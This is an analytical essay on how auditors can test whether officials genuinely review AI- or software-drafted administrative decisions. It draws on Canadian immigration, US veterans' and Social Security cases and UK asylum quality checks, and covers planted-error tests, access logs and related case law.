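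In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a researcher at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) recounts the case from Toronto Star reporting. According to the refusal letter, Adé's job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter listed those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming. Adé had never done such work or mentioned it in her application.

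The letter carried a notice that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, but that an officer had verified all generated content and AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department later said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it, as Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports. The department reopened the file when Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked it to reconsider. Neither Powell nor Peoples Gazette reports a final decision.

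The published accounts don't explain how the wrong duties got into the letter. An AI summary may have invented them, in which case the officer probably refused the application because of them. Or the officer may have found a real mismatch in the documents, which software then described wrongly. The text could even have come from another applicant's file. The department's response best fits an error introduced after the decision. Whatever the cause, an officer who compared one paragraph of the letter with the application would have seen that it described a different job.

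The department's rules make this kind of mistake possible. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's briefing note for its minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), says staff may not use generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". Yet the department also uses generative AI to create summaries, and a summary that an officer reads before deciding a case supports the decision.

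"I would love to see what the officer saw," Vukelic said. To see that, an auditor needs the draft as the officer received it and a log of the documents the officer opened before signing. Auditors can also use the notice to list the AI-assisted refusals. They could then find out whether Adé's case was a rare accident by comparing the job duties in each letter with the application, which should take only a few minutes per file.

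Since 26 May 2026, most people refused permanent residence have received the officer's decision note with the refusal letter, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. This should help applicants spot such mistakes sooner. The note doesn't prove the officer read the file, since software can help write a note as easily as a letter.

### The veterans' hypertension tool

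After a wrong decision, it can be hard to tell whether the reviewer missed a machine's error or made a separate one. One example involves VA's hypertension tool, which did not use generative AI. From December 2021, it extracted blood pressure readings from medical records and put them on a summary sheet for the official rating the claim.

The tool included false evidence, missed relevant information, failed to recognise duplicates and did not search all of VA's health record systems, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). Auditors found deficiencies in 37 percent of the first 30 summary sheets they checked and 57 percent of the next 30, or 28 of 60 in total, according to the news report *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023). They also found inaccurate decisions in 16 of the 60 claims, as quoted in OrangeSlices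 AI's *VA OIG*.

The VA Office of Inspector General (2023), in its own summary, attributes the wrong decisions mainly to confusing guidance, which seems more likely than the news report's explanation that the faulty sheets caused them. Staff had misjudged which blood pressure readings were predominant, or whether they had enough evidence to decide without a medical examination, and they would have had to make both judgements even if the sheets had been correct.

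These figures can't give a catch rate, because they don't show how many of the 16 wrong decisions followed one of the 28 deficient sheets. Even if all 16 did, staff decided the other 12 cases correctly, which may be because they noticed the faults or because the faults didn't matter. VA still required staff to review all the evidence by hand, and if they did, a missing reading should have done no harm. Auditors could learn much more by recording, for each claim, whether the sheet was faulty, whether the reviewer corrected the fault and whether the decision was wrong.

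### Time with the evidence open

A case system can log when a reviewer opens a document, which pages appear on screen and when the reviewer signs. These logs can rule out a real review. For example, an official who signs a refusal 40 seconds after first opening a 900-page file can't have read it. But a long viewing time is weak evidence of review, because a document can sit open behind another window. A quick signature can also be legitimate if the official read the file the day before or knew which test result would decide the claim.

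Average review times are even harder to interpret. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, a Canadian immigration lawyer, who points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Two minutes might be enough for a simple visitor visa but is very little for a student's detailed study plan. An auditor would need separate times for approvals and refusals for each type of application.

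Staff can easily game a minimum review time by leaving files open, but faking having opened the right page is harder. For each decision in a sample, the auditor can identify the page on which the result depends and check whether the reviewer opened it. Suppose reviewers never opened that page in 120 of 400 denials, and auditors find errors in 18 of those 120 (15 percent) but in only 14 of the other 280 (5 percent). The difference suggests that skipping the page leads to more errors, though those 120 cases may also have been harder.

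The log should also record whether the reviewer opened any page the draft did not cite, since a reviewer who follows only the draft's links won't find what it left out.

### Edits to drafts

An auditor can compare each draft with the signed decision to see what the reviewer changed. If a reviewer signs hundreds of drafts in a row without changing them, the auditor has good reason to reread some. This doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because sound drafts need no changes.

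As in the Colorado trial, the amount of editing doesn't show whether reviewers corrected the drafts that were wrong. Changing "can" to "cannot" adds only three letters but may reverse the result. This measure is also the easiest to game, since reviewers can swap a few words before signing.

Auditors should sort edits by whether they change a finding, add or remove evidence, correct a legal rule or only improve the style. The catch rate is the share of drafts in which an edit fixed the fault, out of a sample that auditors have independently found to be wrong.

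### Overrides

An override rate is the share of the software's drafts that reviewers reject. The rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers think for themselves, though agencies may cite it as proof. The hypothetical offices below each handle 1,000 drafts. In this example, reviewers correct every wrong draft they override and introduce an error whenever they override a sound one.

| Office | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts overridden | Sound drafts overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions issued |
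|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B issues nine times as many wrong decisions. Office C has the lowest override rate and issues no wrong decisions. To tell these offices apart, an auditor has to check whether the overrides were right and read some of the drafts that reviewers accepted.

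#### VA's override review

VA's rating software uses fixed rules to calculate ratings and warn staff about possible mistakes. Claims processors can override a calculated rating or a warning. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that they did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Overrides the auditors read | Unwarranted or badly justified |
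|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about repeat medical examinations | 660 | 137 | 75% |
| Warnings about paying twice for the same symptoms | 25,900 | 61 | 36% |
| Ratings, start dates and warnings about housebound benefits | 24,100 | 46 | None found |

The first two rows cover the group mentioned earlier, in which about 9,900 of 26,600 overrides had faults. In about 5,200, the processor should have followed the warning. In one case, a processor gave a veteran separate ratings for flat feet and heel pain based on the same foot pain, and VA overpaid about $3,700. In the other 4,700 or so, the override was right but the recorded reason was inadequate. Roughly nine in ten of all 50,800 overrides were therefore the right decision.

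The estimate of 9,900 is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 7,200 to 12,500, because most of it comes from only 61 overrides. The result in the last row is also less certain than it looks. The auditors read 24 overrides of the ratings calculator and found them all warranted, but when VA's own staff examined overrides in fiscal 2025, with a focus on that calculator, they judged only about 64 percent accurate. If that were the true rate, the chance of all 24 being warranted would be about one in 45,000. The two teams must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

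The review did not cover warnings that staff followed or calculations they accepted, so it can't show how often they went along with a mistake. The count of overrides also needed correcting, because almost one in ten recorded overrides did not match the final decision. In some of these cases, the processor had reversed the override before finishing.

VA used to check overrides routinely. It gave the job to its quality teams in January 2018, removed the procedures in February 2019 and dropped the duty in July 2020. Staff had found the lists slow to work through and the overrides mostly correct. They may well have been right about overrides as a whole, but three quarters could still be faulty in a small category. The review has no error rate from before 2019, so it doesn't show that overrides got worse after the checks stopped. VA has agreed to restore the checks and plans to do so by the end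 of 2026.

#### Having to justify an override

VA requires a reason for every override but had not published guidance on what a good reason should contain. For some warnings, processors pick the reason from a list, and a hurried processor can pick any reason on it. Staff can also raise their override rate by rejecting harmless suggestions.

A stricter rule could discourage overrides that claimants need. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied Avola, a rule-based tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might feel pressure to agree with Avola because they were short of time and would have to explain any disagreement to quality staff. No caseworkers took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether they feel this pressure. The concern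 is plausible, though, because agreeing takes less work. An agency could reduce the imbalance by also asking reviewers to justify a random selection of the drafts they accept.

The city also could not say how often Avola was wrong. In its impact assessment, it acknowledged errors but called them "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without an error rate, a low override rate could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it.

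### Blind and assisted decisions

To measure how strongly drafts influence reviewers, an agency can have a second official decide some of the same cases without seeing the draft. Suppose that across 200 cases, the reviewers who saw the draft reached the same result as the draft 96 percent of the time, and the officials who did not see it did so 82 percent of the time. The 14-point difference, with a margin of error of about 6 points, is an estimate of the draft's influence.

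That pull isn't always harmful. If the drafts are more accurate than unaided officials, reviewers should agree with them more often than blind officials do. An expert panel has to judge which decision was right. It should also review some cases where the reviewer, the blind official and the draft all agreed, because both officials can miss a document that was also left out of the draft.

An auditor who blames the software for every difference between the two officials will misread the comparison, because people disagree about close cases even without software. Adding another blind official shows how much disagreement is normal.

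Staff could undermine the test by looking up the draft or asking the first reviewer what it proposed. Managers could also give the blind cases to their best people. The auditor should therefore choose both the cases and the officials at random, and block access to the draft. The main drawback is the time required. At four hours per case, 200 blind decisions take 800 hours, so the test is better suited to occasional use than to routine monitoring.

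In a version that takes fewer resources, reviewers record a provisional finding before they see the draft. Auditors can then see how often the draft changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better. But a reviewer in a hurry may type in anything to get to the draft. Forming a view first may also make reviewers more careful. The results would then not describe ordinary review, but the added care would be a reason to keep the step permanently.

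### Planted errors

The most direct test is to send reviewers drafts with known faults. An auditor takes closed cases with settled answers, replaces the identifying details and writes a faulty draft for each. The drafts go through the normal queue, and reviewers get their usual time and credit. After the reviewer signs, the auditor withdraws the decision before it can reach anyone.

The agency needs at least two safeguards for the withdrawal. For example, its payment and mailing systems could reject all test case numbers, while a staff member checks every day that each signed test case is still on hold. Using closed cases also means no real claimant has to wait.

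Suppose auditors plant 60 wrong drafts and reviewers correct 39. The catch rate is 39 ÷ 60 = 65 percent. A standard formula for the range, called the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.65, n is 60 and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which gives a range of about 52 to 76 percent. The agency can't claim that its reviewers catch nearly all wrong drafts, but it doesn't know whether they miss a quarter of them or almost half.

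The overall rate also depends on which errors the auditors chose to plant. Suppose the 60 drafts contained equal numbers of four faults.

| Planted fault | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Invented fact | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Text from another file | 13 of 15 | 87% | 62–96% |
| Repealed rule | 8 of 15 | 53% | 30–75% |

If 70 percent of the faults in real drafts were omissions and each of the other types made up 10 percent, the catch rate for real faults would be about 50 percent, not 65. Auditors should therefore plant copies of faults they have found in real drafts and weight the results by how common each type is. The intervals for individual fault types are very wide, so an agency worried about omissions should plant more than 15 of them.

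The 60 results may not be independent either. If 12 reviewers each receive five planted drafts, one careless reviewer can account for several misses. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person, the 60 drafts provide only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the range widens to about 48 to 79 percent.

Five drafts are also far too few to judge an individual reviewer. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 65 percent would catch two or fewer of the five almost a quarter of the time. If managers use these results to discipline people, they will punish many ordinary reviewers for bad luck and give all reviewers a strong reason to identify the test cases.

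Staff could recognise planted cases by an old form or an odd case number and warn their colleagues. Too many planted errors would make reviewers unusually alert. Managers could game the test by choosing errors that anyone would catch. Someone outside the unit should therefore choose the errors and spread the planted cases thinly over several months. The agency can tell staff that it runs such tests without telling them when.

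The test should include sound drafts, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. If reviewers spoil 3 of 60 sound drafts, the spoil rate is 5 percent, with a range of about 2 to 14 percent. A catch should count only if the reviewer fixes the planted error, so a reviewer who rewrites the introduction but leaves an invented fact in place has missed it.

A planted test can also show whether simpler measures, such as page logs, track careful review. Suppose that in 34 of the 60 cases, reviewers opened a page the draft did not cite, and they caught 27 of those errors (79 percent). In the other 26 cases, they caught only 12 (46 percent). The agency could then use its page logs to watch for declining care between tests. It should repeat the comparison from time to time, because staff who learn about the measure may start opening pages just to appear careful.

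### What the law requires of the person who signs

Canadian courts mostly judge the decision and its reasons, not how closely the official examined the file. The leading case is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). An Iranian man who planned to start a lift installation business was refused a work permit and argued that software called Chinook had produced the decision. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. Brown held that the court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, because doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

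The department says that Chinook contains no AI. It describes the tool as a Microsoft Excel-based display of information from its case system (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). The leading ruling on AI assistance may therefore concern a tool that contains no AI, and a court might look more closely at software that writes the reasons itself.

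Karas and Asadi show that later applicants have had to link the software to a specific error. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the court set aside a refusal because the reasons, mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the applicant won because the officer had not properly considered her study plan, though the court did not find that Chinook had caused this.

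The 2024 *Mehrara* case shows how hard it can be for an applicant to make that connection. The court set aside the refusal because the officer's reasons did not answer detailed evidence. But according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, it did not require the department to produce the officer's working notes from Chinook. It also rejected the applicants' estimate of how little time the officer had, because it rested on untested assumptions. A log could have shown how much time the officer actually spent. The judge warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, makes the broader criticism that applicants must prove what a tool did, often without access to the information they need.

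Courts also presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless something shows otherwise. That rule is workable for a judge hearing one case, but an auditor can't adopt it because the audit is testing whether officers look at the evidence.

Judging the reasons catches some plain errors even when nobody knows whether a person or an AI made them. In November 2026 the Federal Court overturned a decision to remove a man's refugee status because the tribunal member had quoted a court ruling that did not exist, as Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*. The invented quotation answered the main legal question in the case. Nobody showed that the member had used AI, though the error looks like a typical AI one. The man's lawyer thought carelessness was more likely, and the tribunal tells its members not to write decisions with AI.

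This approach works less well when a decision reads smoothly but leaves something out, because the applicant has to notice the omission and pay for a court case. A low rate of court defeats is therefore weak evidence of real review.

Under EU law, what the human did matters more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. European data-protection regulators say in their guidance that an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

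An official's signature may not stop a decision from counting as automated, even when a different organisation makes the final choice. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An official who almost always signs the AI draft might resemble that lender, but the case concerned a private credit agency, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies to benefit or asylum decisions. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the official failed to check, as offices A, B and C show.

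The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include many used to assess benefits and asylum claims. Providers must design these systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias and reject the output. Neither law sets a minimum catch rate. A regulator who doubted an agency's claim of human involvement would need much the same evidence as an auditor, starting with the original drafts and the access logs.

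## Quality-assurance programmes that worked and that failed

Planted errors and access logs show how carefully reviewers are working now. A quality-assurance programme is also supposed to improve later decisions, but few agencies have tested whether theirs does. The best-documented programmes belong to the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, Social Security's Appeals Council and the UK Home Office. People wrote nearly all the decisions these programmes checked, so the results don't show how well a programme would catch errors by generative AI. But an agency that starts using AI drafts will probably check them with its existing programme.

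### Due process through management

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer people a hearing before it cuts off their welfare benefits. The ruling rested on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and relied on claimants to expose an agency's mistakes by giving evidence and arguing their case. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, credit Jerry Mashaw with a different approach. In a 1974 article on welfare claims, he argued that fairness also depends on how an agency designs, supervises and keeps improving its system. This matters most where few people appeal, because an agency that finds and fixes a faulty template helps even claimants who never ask for a hearing.

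Marcus and colleagues want US courts to treat this kind of management as part of due process in their own high-volume cases, such as evictions and debt collection. They find some support in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which the Supreme Court required "substitute procedural safeguards" for a father who faced jail over unpaid child support and had no lawyer. Their proposal would change the law, because the test that courts have applied since 1976 still looks mainly at the procedures available to each individual.

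In 1973, drawing on Mashaw's work, ACUS urged federal agencies to measure the quality of their decisions statistically. It renewed the call in 2021, as The Regulatory Review describes, advising agencies to consider a quality-assurance system that promotes fairness, consistency and timeliness as well as accuracy. It said agencies should record enough data to find recurring problems and disclose how the system works. It also suggested that they consider releasing case data without names, so that outsiders can test whether the programme achieves its aims.

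ACUS leaves the design to each agency, because a method that suits a large agency may be too expensive for a small one. The choices it sets out are useful for comparing programmes.

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | Social Security's Appeals Council | Home Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Full-time staff attorneys | Appeals judges and their analysts, helped by software | Technical specialists, whom senior caseworkers are supposed to check |
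| Which cases? | A random 5–10% of drafts in 2003–2016, about 300 a month by 2023 | Decisions that claimants appeal, plus drafts that staff run through the software | A target of 2% of decisions and 2% of interviews |
| By what standard? | Legal error, and more recently only "undebatable" error | Accurate facts, adequate procedure, support in the record and compliance with policy | A five-point score |
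| At what stage? | Before the decision goes out | After the hearing decision, or during drafting with the software | After the caseworker's interview or decision |
| What follows? | A memo that the judge may reject | A remand, training, clearer rules or an on-screen alert | Correction of faulty decisions, with patchy feedback |

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

In fiscal 1998, the Board set up its first programme for scoring its own accuracy, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*. From 2003 to 2016, staff attorneys read a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so he or she could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that came back on appeal.

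The random selection created a natural experiment. The drafts that attorneys read were like the others on average, so any large difference in later outcomes should be due to the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. A version from February 2019 describes the same result in terms of appeals and reversals.

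With so many cases, even quite a small effect could have been detected. If attorneys reviewed 30,000 of the cases and veterans appealed about 8.5 percent of all decisions, the recent rate, the margin of error on the difference in appeal rates would be about 0.3 percentage points.

Even so, a programme that reports few errors can't prevent many remands. Suppose attorneys found an error in 6 percent of drafts and judges corrected every one. If the court would otherwise have returned 7 percent of those decisions, roughly the recent rate for all Board decisions, the corrections would have reduced the remand rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a tiny one. The more interesting question is why the attorneys would report so few errors when the court returns most of the decisions that veterans appeal.

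#### A target that discouraged correction

Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme probably failed by design, because meeting its accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. One of them, David Ames, was a former chief of the office that ran the programme, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a release from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

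The way the Board calculates accuracy helps explain the conflict. Its accuracy rate is the share of sampled drafts in which reviewers report no error, so each faulty draft they report lowers the rate, even if the judge corrects it before the veteran sees it.

Suppose attorneys read 1,000 drafts, and 200 have faults that would lead a court to send the decision back. If the attorneys report all 200 and the judges correct them, 200 veterans get better decisions, but the Board has to publish an accuracy rate of 80 percent. Reporting only the 60 most blatant faults would raise the rate to 94 percent and let 140 faulty decisions go out. Managers who answer to Congress for the rate therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow definition of error.

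The Board of Veterans' Appeals decided 85,288 cases in 2018, 62 percent more than the year before, and still reported 94 percent accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. Ames said that the Board had wasted some of its most talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). Reviewers can keep the accuracy rate high by reporting fewer errors, so it is poor evidence that the Board sped up without making more mistakes, though it may have.

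#### The Board's programme since 2016

By 2023 the Board had made errors hard to report. GAO found that a reviewer who spotted one had to take it to a twice-weekly meeting, where most of the office's attorneys and their chief had to agree. The judge could then ignore the resulting memo, and nobody tracked whether judges made the corrections. One official calculated the accuracy rate without anyone checking the work, and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. Board officials said that reducing the court's remands was not their goal, although it had been a stated aim of the programme that Ho and colleagues studied.

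The Board has since fixed some of this. Under a procedure from December 2024, more than one official must take part in the calculation, and judges have 10 days to say whether they will correct an error. Officials told GAO that judges' compliance rate has remained high. The compliance rate is based on judges saying they have made a correction or will make one, so an auditor should still compare the drafts with the decisions that went out.

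By March 2025 the Board had also hired a consultant to study the causes of errors, and officials said they were sending judges monthly reports on the decisions the court had returned. These changes are sensible, but learning whether they reduce remands would take a long time. At 300 drafts a month, the margin of error on the difference in remand rates would still be about half a percentage point after three years.

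### Social Security's Appeals Council

The Appeals Council put more effort into finding out why decisions went wrong, as *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes. Analysts had been writing free-form notes on each case, which were hard to compare. The Council's members turned SSA's policies into a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision, and built an electronic form that took analysts through it. The resulting data included the Council's and the federal courts' reasons for sending cases back.

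Staff could then map how often each type of error occurred in each hearing office. They carried out focused reviews of how particular judges weighed evidence and applied policy, and offered online training on each reason for remand. They also proposed changes to unclear rules and made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals.

They found nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable decision but occasionally didn't. A memo about one draft may fix that draft, but a judge who has used the same shortcut 200 times without trouble has little reason to give it up. Evidence that the shortcut keeps causing remands is more persuasive.

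The appellate office's output rose from 94 completed cases per staff member in fiscal 2009 to 161 in fiscal 2017. This is the clearest measured change, but little of it can be attributed to the feedback to judges, because over the same period the office set numerical output standards, reorganised its workflow and cut the time new staff needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Higher output also doesn't show that hearing decisions improved.

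In another project, the office gave staff batches of similar cases so they would spend less time looking up the same rules. This appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo faulty work, but SSA used it only for a limited time.

#### Software that checks drafts

The office's best-known product is Insight, which checks decisions for about 30 quality problems. It uses language processing, fixed rules and machine learning, but not generative AI. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, retrieves other data about the claimant and looks for conflicts. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related rule that the decision cites. It alerts the user to a possible problem but gives no instructions for fixing it. Appeals staff have had Insight since late 2017. Hearing offices have had it since late 2018, so their staff can correct a draft before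 it goes out.

SSA's internal studies associated Insight with more corrections during drafting, better detection of problems on appeal and more efficient work. An early trial found that it didn't slow staff down, and a large majority of the users who answered a survey thought its feedback was accurate. But staff volunteered for that trial, and volunteers may be more careful or enthusiastic than their colleagues. Correcting more of the problems that Insight flags also doesn't necessarily produce more correct results, because Insight may have no alert for the error that matters.

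Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands have been limited. They also disclose that Glaze created Insight and that another author, Gerald Ray, led many of the office's projects. Their account is valuable as a description of how the programme operated, but it isn't an independent test of whether it was effective.

The Appeals Council's remand rate almost doubled, to 18 percent, between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024. If Insight had greatly improved hearing decisions, the Council should have found fewer reasons to send them back. But the increase doesn't prove that Insight failed, because the Council was completing far fewer requests by 2024, and its staff use the software too, so they may be finding more faults in decisions that are no worse.

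SSA could have avoided this uncertainty by turning on the alerts for a random half of drafts. Detecting a fall in the remand rate from 18 to 16 percent would take about 5,500 appealed decisions in each group. The Council completed more than 70,000 requests for review in fiscal 2024, which is more than enough for a trial of that size.

SSA still listed Insight in its inventory of AI uses in 2024, but there is less evidence about the rest of the programme. SSA's published lists of remand reasons show that its staff still code them, but not whether judges still get the same training and feedback. That would be worth finding out before SSA uses generative AI to write rationales.

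### The Home Office's asylum checks

Home Office reviewers give each sampled asylum decision a score from 1 to 5. A decision with only minor errors scores 1 or 2, depending on how many there are. One significant error, such as a serious omission, brings the score to 3. A decision with a "fail" error, which makes the result unreliable, scores 4 if the reviewer thinks the result is probably correct anyway, and 5 if the result is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding.

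The Home Office wants at least 75 percent of decisions to score 1 or 2, which it counts as satisfactory. Tuckett (2026), the current chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (the same title as Neal's report) that none of the main decision units was meeting this target. The inspectors calculated the figures below from Home Office data on adult claims.

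| Period | Decisions scored | Satisfactory (1–2) | Unsatisfactory, but result accepted (3–4) | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

The scores have improved since the 2023 backlog drive, though the last two periods overlap by five months. The units did better before the drive. Between July 2019 and December 2020, they met the 75 percent target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others.

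The National Audit Office reported that 42 percent of decisions sampled in the 12 months to May 2025 had significant or fail errors. Most of these decisions scored 3 or 4, so the figure doesn't mean that 42 percent of claimants got the wrong result. The exact error rate is also uncertain. For the 12 months to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 46 percent of decisions were unsatisfactory, while the Home Office's own figure was 38 percent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

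#### Six percent or forty-six

In February 2026 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had delayed its 2024/25 quality figures while it reviewed the methodology and the thresholds for publication. When the department resumed publication, it described decisions with scores of 1 to 4 as "correct", according to the immigration newsletter *A quick one from me on the stats*. By that definition about 6 percent of decisions are incorrect. The department also published the breakdown into five scores, which is more informative than the single percentage it used to give. But a reader who sees only the headline could think that a decision with a serious omission had passed.

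The newsletter calls the 6 percent figure "unrealistically generous" and points out that judges allowed 39 percent of the asylum appeals they decided between July and September 2025. That comparison is weak, because the quality sample includes grants as well as refusals, and judges see evidence that the caseworker didn't have. Tuckett's inspection gives better reasons to doubt the figure.

In August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team checked 47 of 348 grants of asylum. Of these, 37 (79 percent) lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore probably incorrect. Based on the routine scores, only about three would be expected. Tuckett cautions that this was one limited exercise, and the team may have picked cases that looked doubtful. Missing evidence also doesn't prove that a claimant wasn't a refugee. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, so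 either those grants were unusual or the routine checks are missing many problems.

To test the Home Office's routine checks, senior caseworkers are supposed to reassess some of the specialists' work every two months, but several units weren't doing so. Where seniors did reassess decisions, they rated only 38 percent satisfactory in the year to October 2025, compared with 54 percent in the routine sample. The specialists may score too generously, or the seniors may have looked at harder cases. The Home Office could find out which by having seniors reassess a random part of the routine sample.

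#### Too few cases for individual feedback

An earlier inspection had recommended that the Home Office meet its target of sampling 3.5 percent of decisions. The department accepted this and closed the recommendation in November 2024, but later cut the target to 2 percent and added a 2 percent sample of interviews. The cut has little effect on the precision of a national estimate, because a sample of about 3,000 decisions has a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points. If those decisions were divided equally among 15 units, each unit would have about 200, with a margin of about 7 points. A caseworker who makes 100 decisions a year can expect reviewers to check only two, which is too few to guide coaching.

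Caseworkers also learn little from appeals. The National Audit Office found some ad hoc reviews of appeal outcomes but no formal way of learning from appeals that claimants won. Since moving to a new case system, the Home Office had been unable to send its decision units data on appeal outcomes. Decision makers told Tuckett's inspectors that feedback from specialists was inconsistent, and there were few checks on whether anyone had fixed the problems.

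High turnover makes feedback even less useful. From April 2024 to May 2025, decision makers left at an annual rate of 42 percent, typically after about 11 months in the job. A judge may not see a refusal from a caseworker's first month until after the caseworker has left.

Of the 252 decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey questions, 84 percent said senior managers prioritised quantity, 2 percent said quality and 11 percent said both. Senior managers told inspectors that the two mattered equally. Only about one in eight decision makers responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. But their answers fit the department's decision to raise productivity targets in July 2025, when no main unit was meeting its quality target.

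The inspectors also found that staff had used chatbots such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the survey, 38 of the 252 decision makers said they had used AI tools other than the department's two official ones, though some uses may have been harmless. A reviewer who sees only the finished letter may not realise that a chatbot wrote part of it, so the routine quality scores may already cover some unlabelled AI-drafted text.

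In March 2025 the Home Office began a quality improvement plan with targeted coaching and central analysis of appeals. Tuckett welcomed the plan but thought it fell short of addressing the system-wide causes. The Home Office accepted all three of the inspection's recommendations in June 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*. The recommendations call for a less divided culture, equal weight for quality and productivity, and better feedback, including from appeals. It is too early to know whether decisions will improve.

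### Features that seem to matter

Only the Board's programme has had a rigorous test, and it failed. The Home Office's programme has missed its own target for more than two years. Social Security's programme has the best claim to success, but most of the evidence comes from people who built it. Comparing the three can still rule out some easy explanations.

| Feature | Board of Veterans' Appeals | Social Security | Home Office |
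|---|---|---|---|
| Random or routine sample | Yes | No, mainly appealed cases | Yes |
| Main measure of success | Its own reviewers' score | Remands by the Council and courts, and output | Its own reviewers' score |
| Correction required | No | Yes after a remand, no after an alert | Yes for scores of 3 and 4 |
| Work on the causes of errors | Little by 2023 | Extensive | Limited, more since 2025 |
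| Decision makers learn how appeals went | Monthly reports by 2025 | Yes | Rarely |

A random sample lets an agency judge whether its quality-assurance programme works, but doesn't make the programme effective. The Board's programme had no measurable effect on appeals, though it had the best sample of the three. Without random selection, nobody could have shown that it was failing. Social Security's programme lacked random selection, so the agency can't show that it succeeded.

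Checking decisions before they go out also isn't enough, since the Board did that too. Requiring corrections isn't enough either. The Home Office sends decisions that score 3 or 4 back to the caseworker, which should help those claimants, but reviewers keep finding similar faults in new decisions.

The choice of target seems more important. The Board and the Home Office both judge themselves by scores their own staff award, and both can raise those scores by defining errors more narrowly. Social Security paid attention to remands, which the hearing judges and their managers don't control. Remands are an imperfect measure too. An agency could instead have outsiders reread a random sample, and credit its reviewers for the errors they find and get corrected. In the example of 1,000 drafts, the attorneys who reported all 200 faults would then get the better score.

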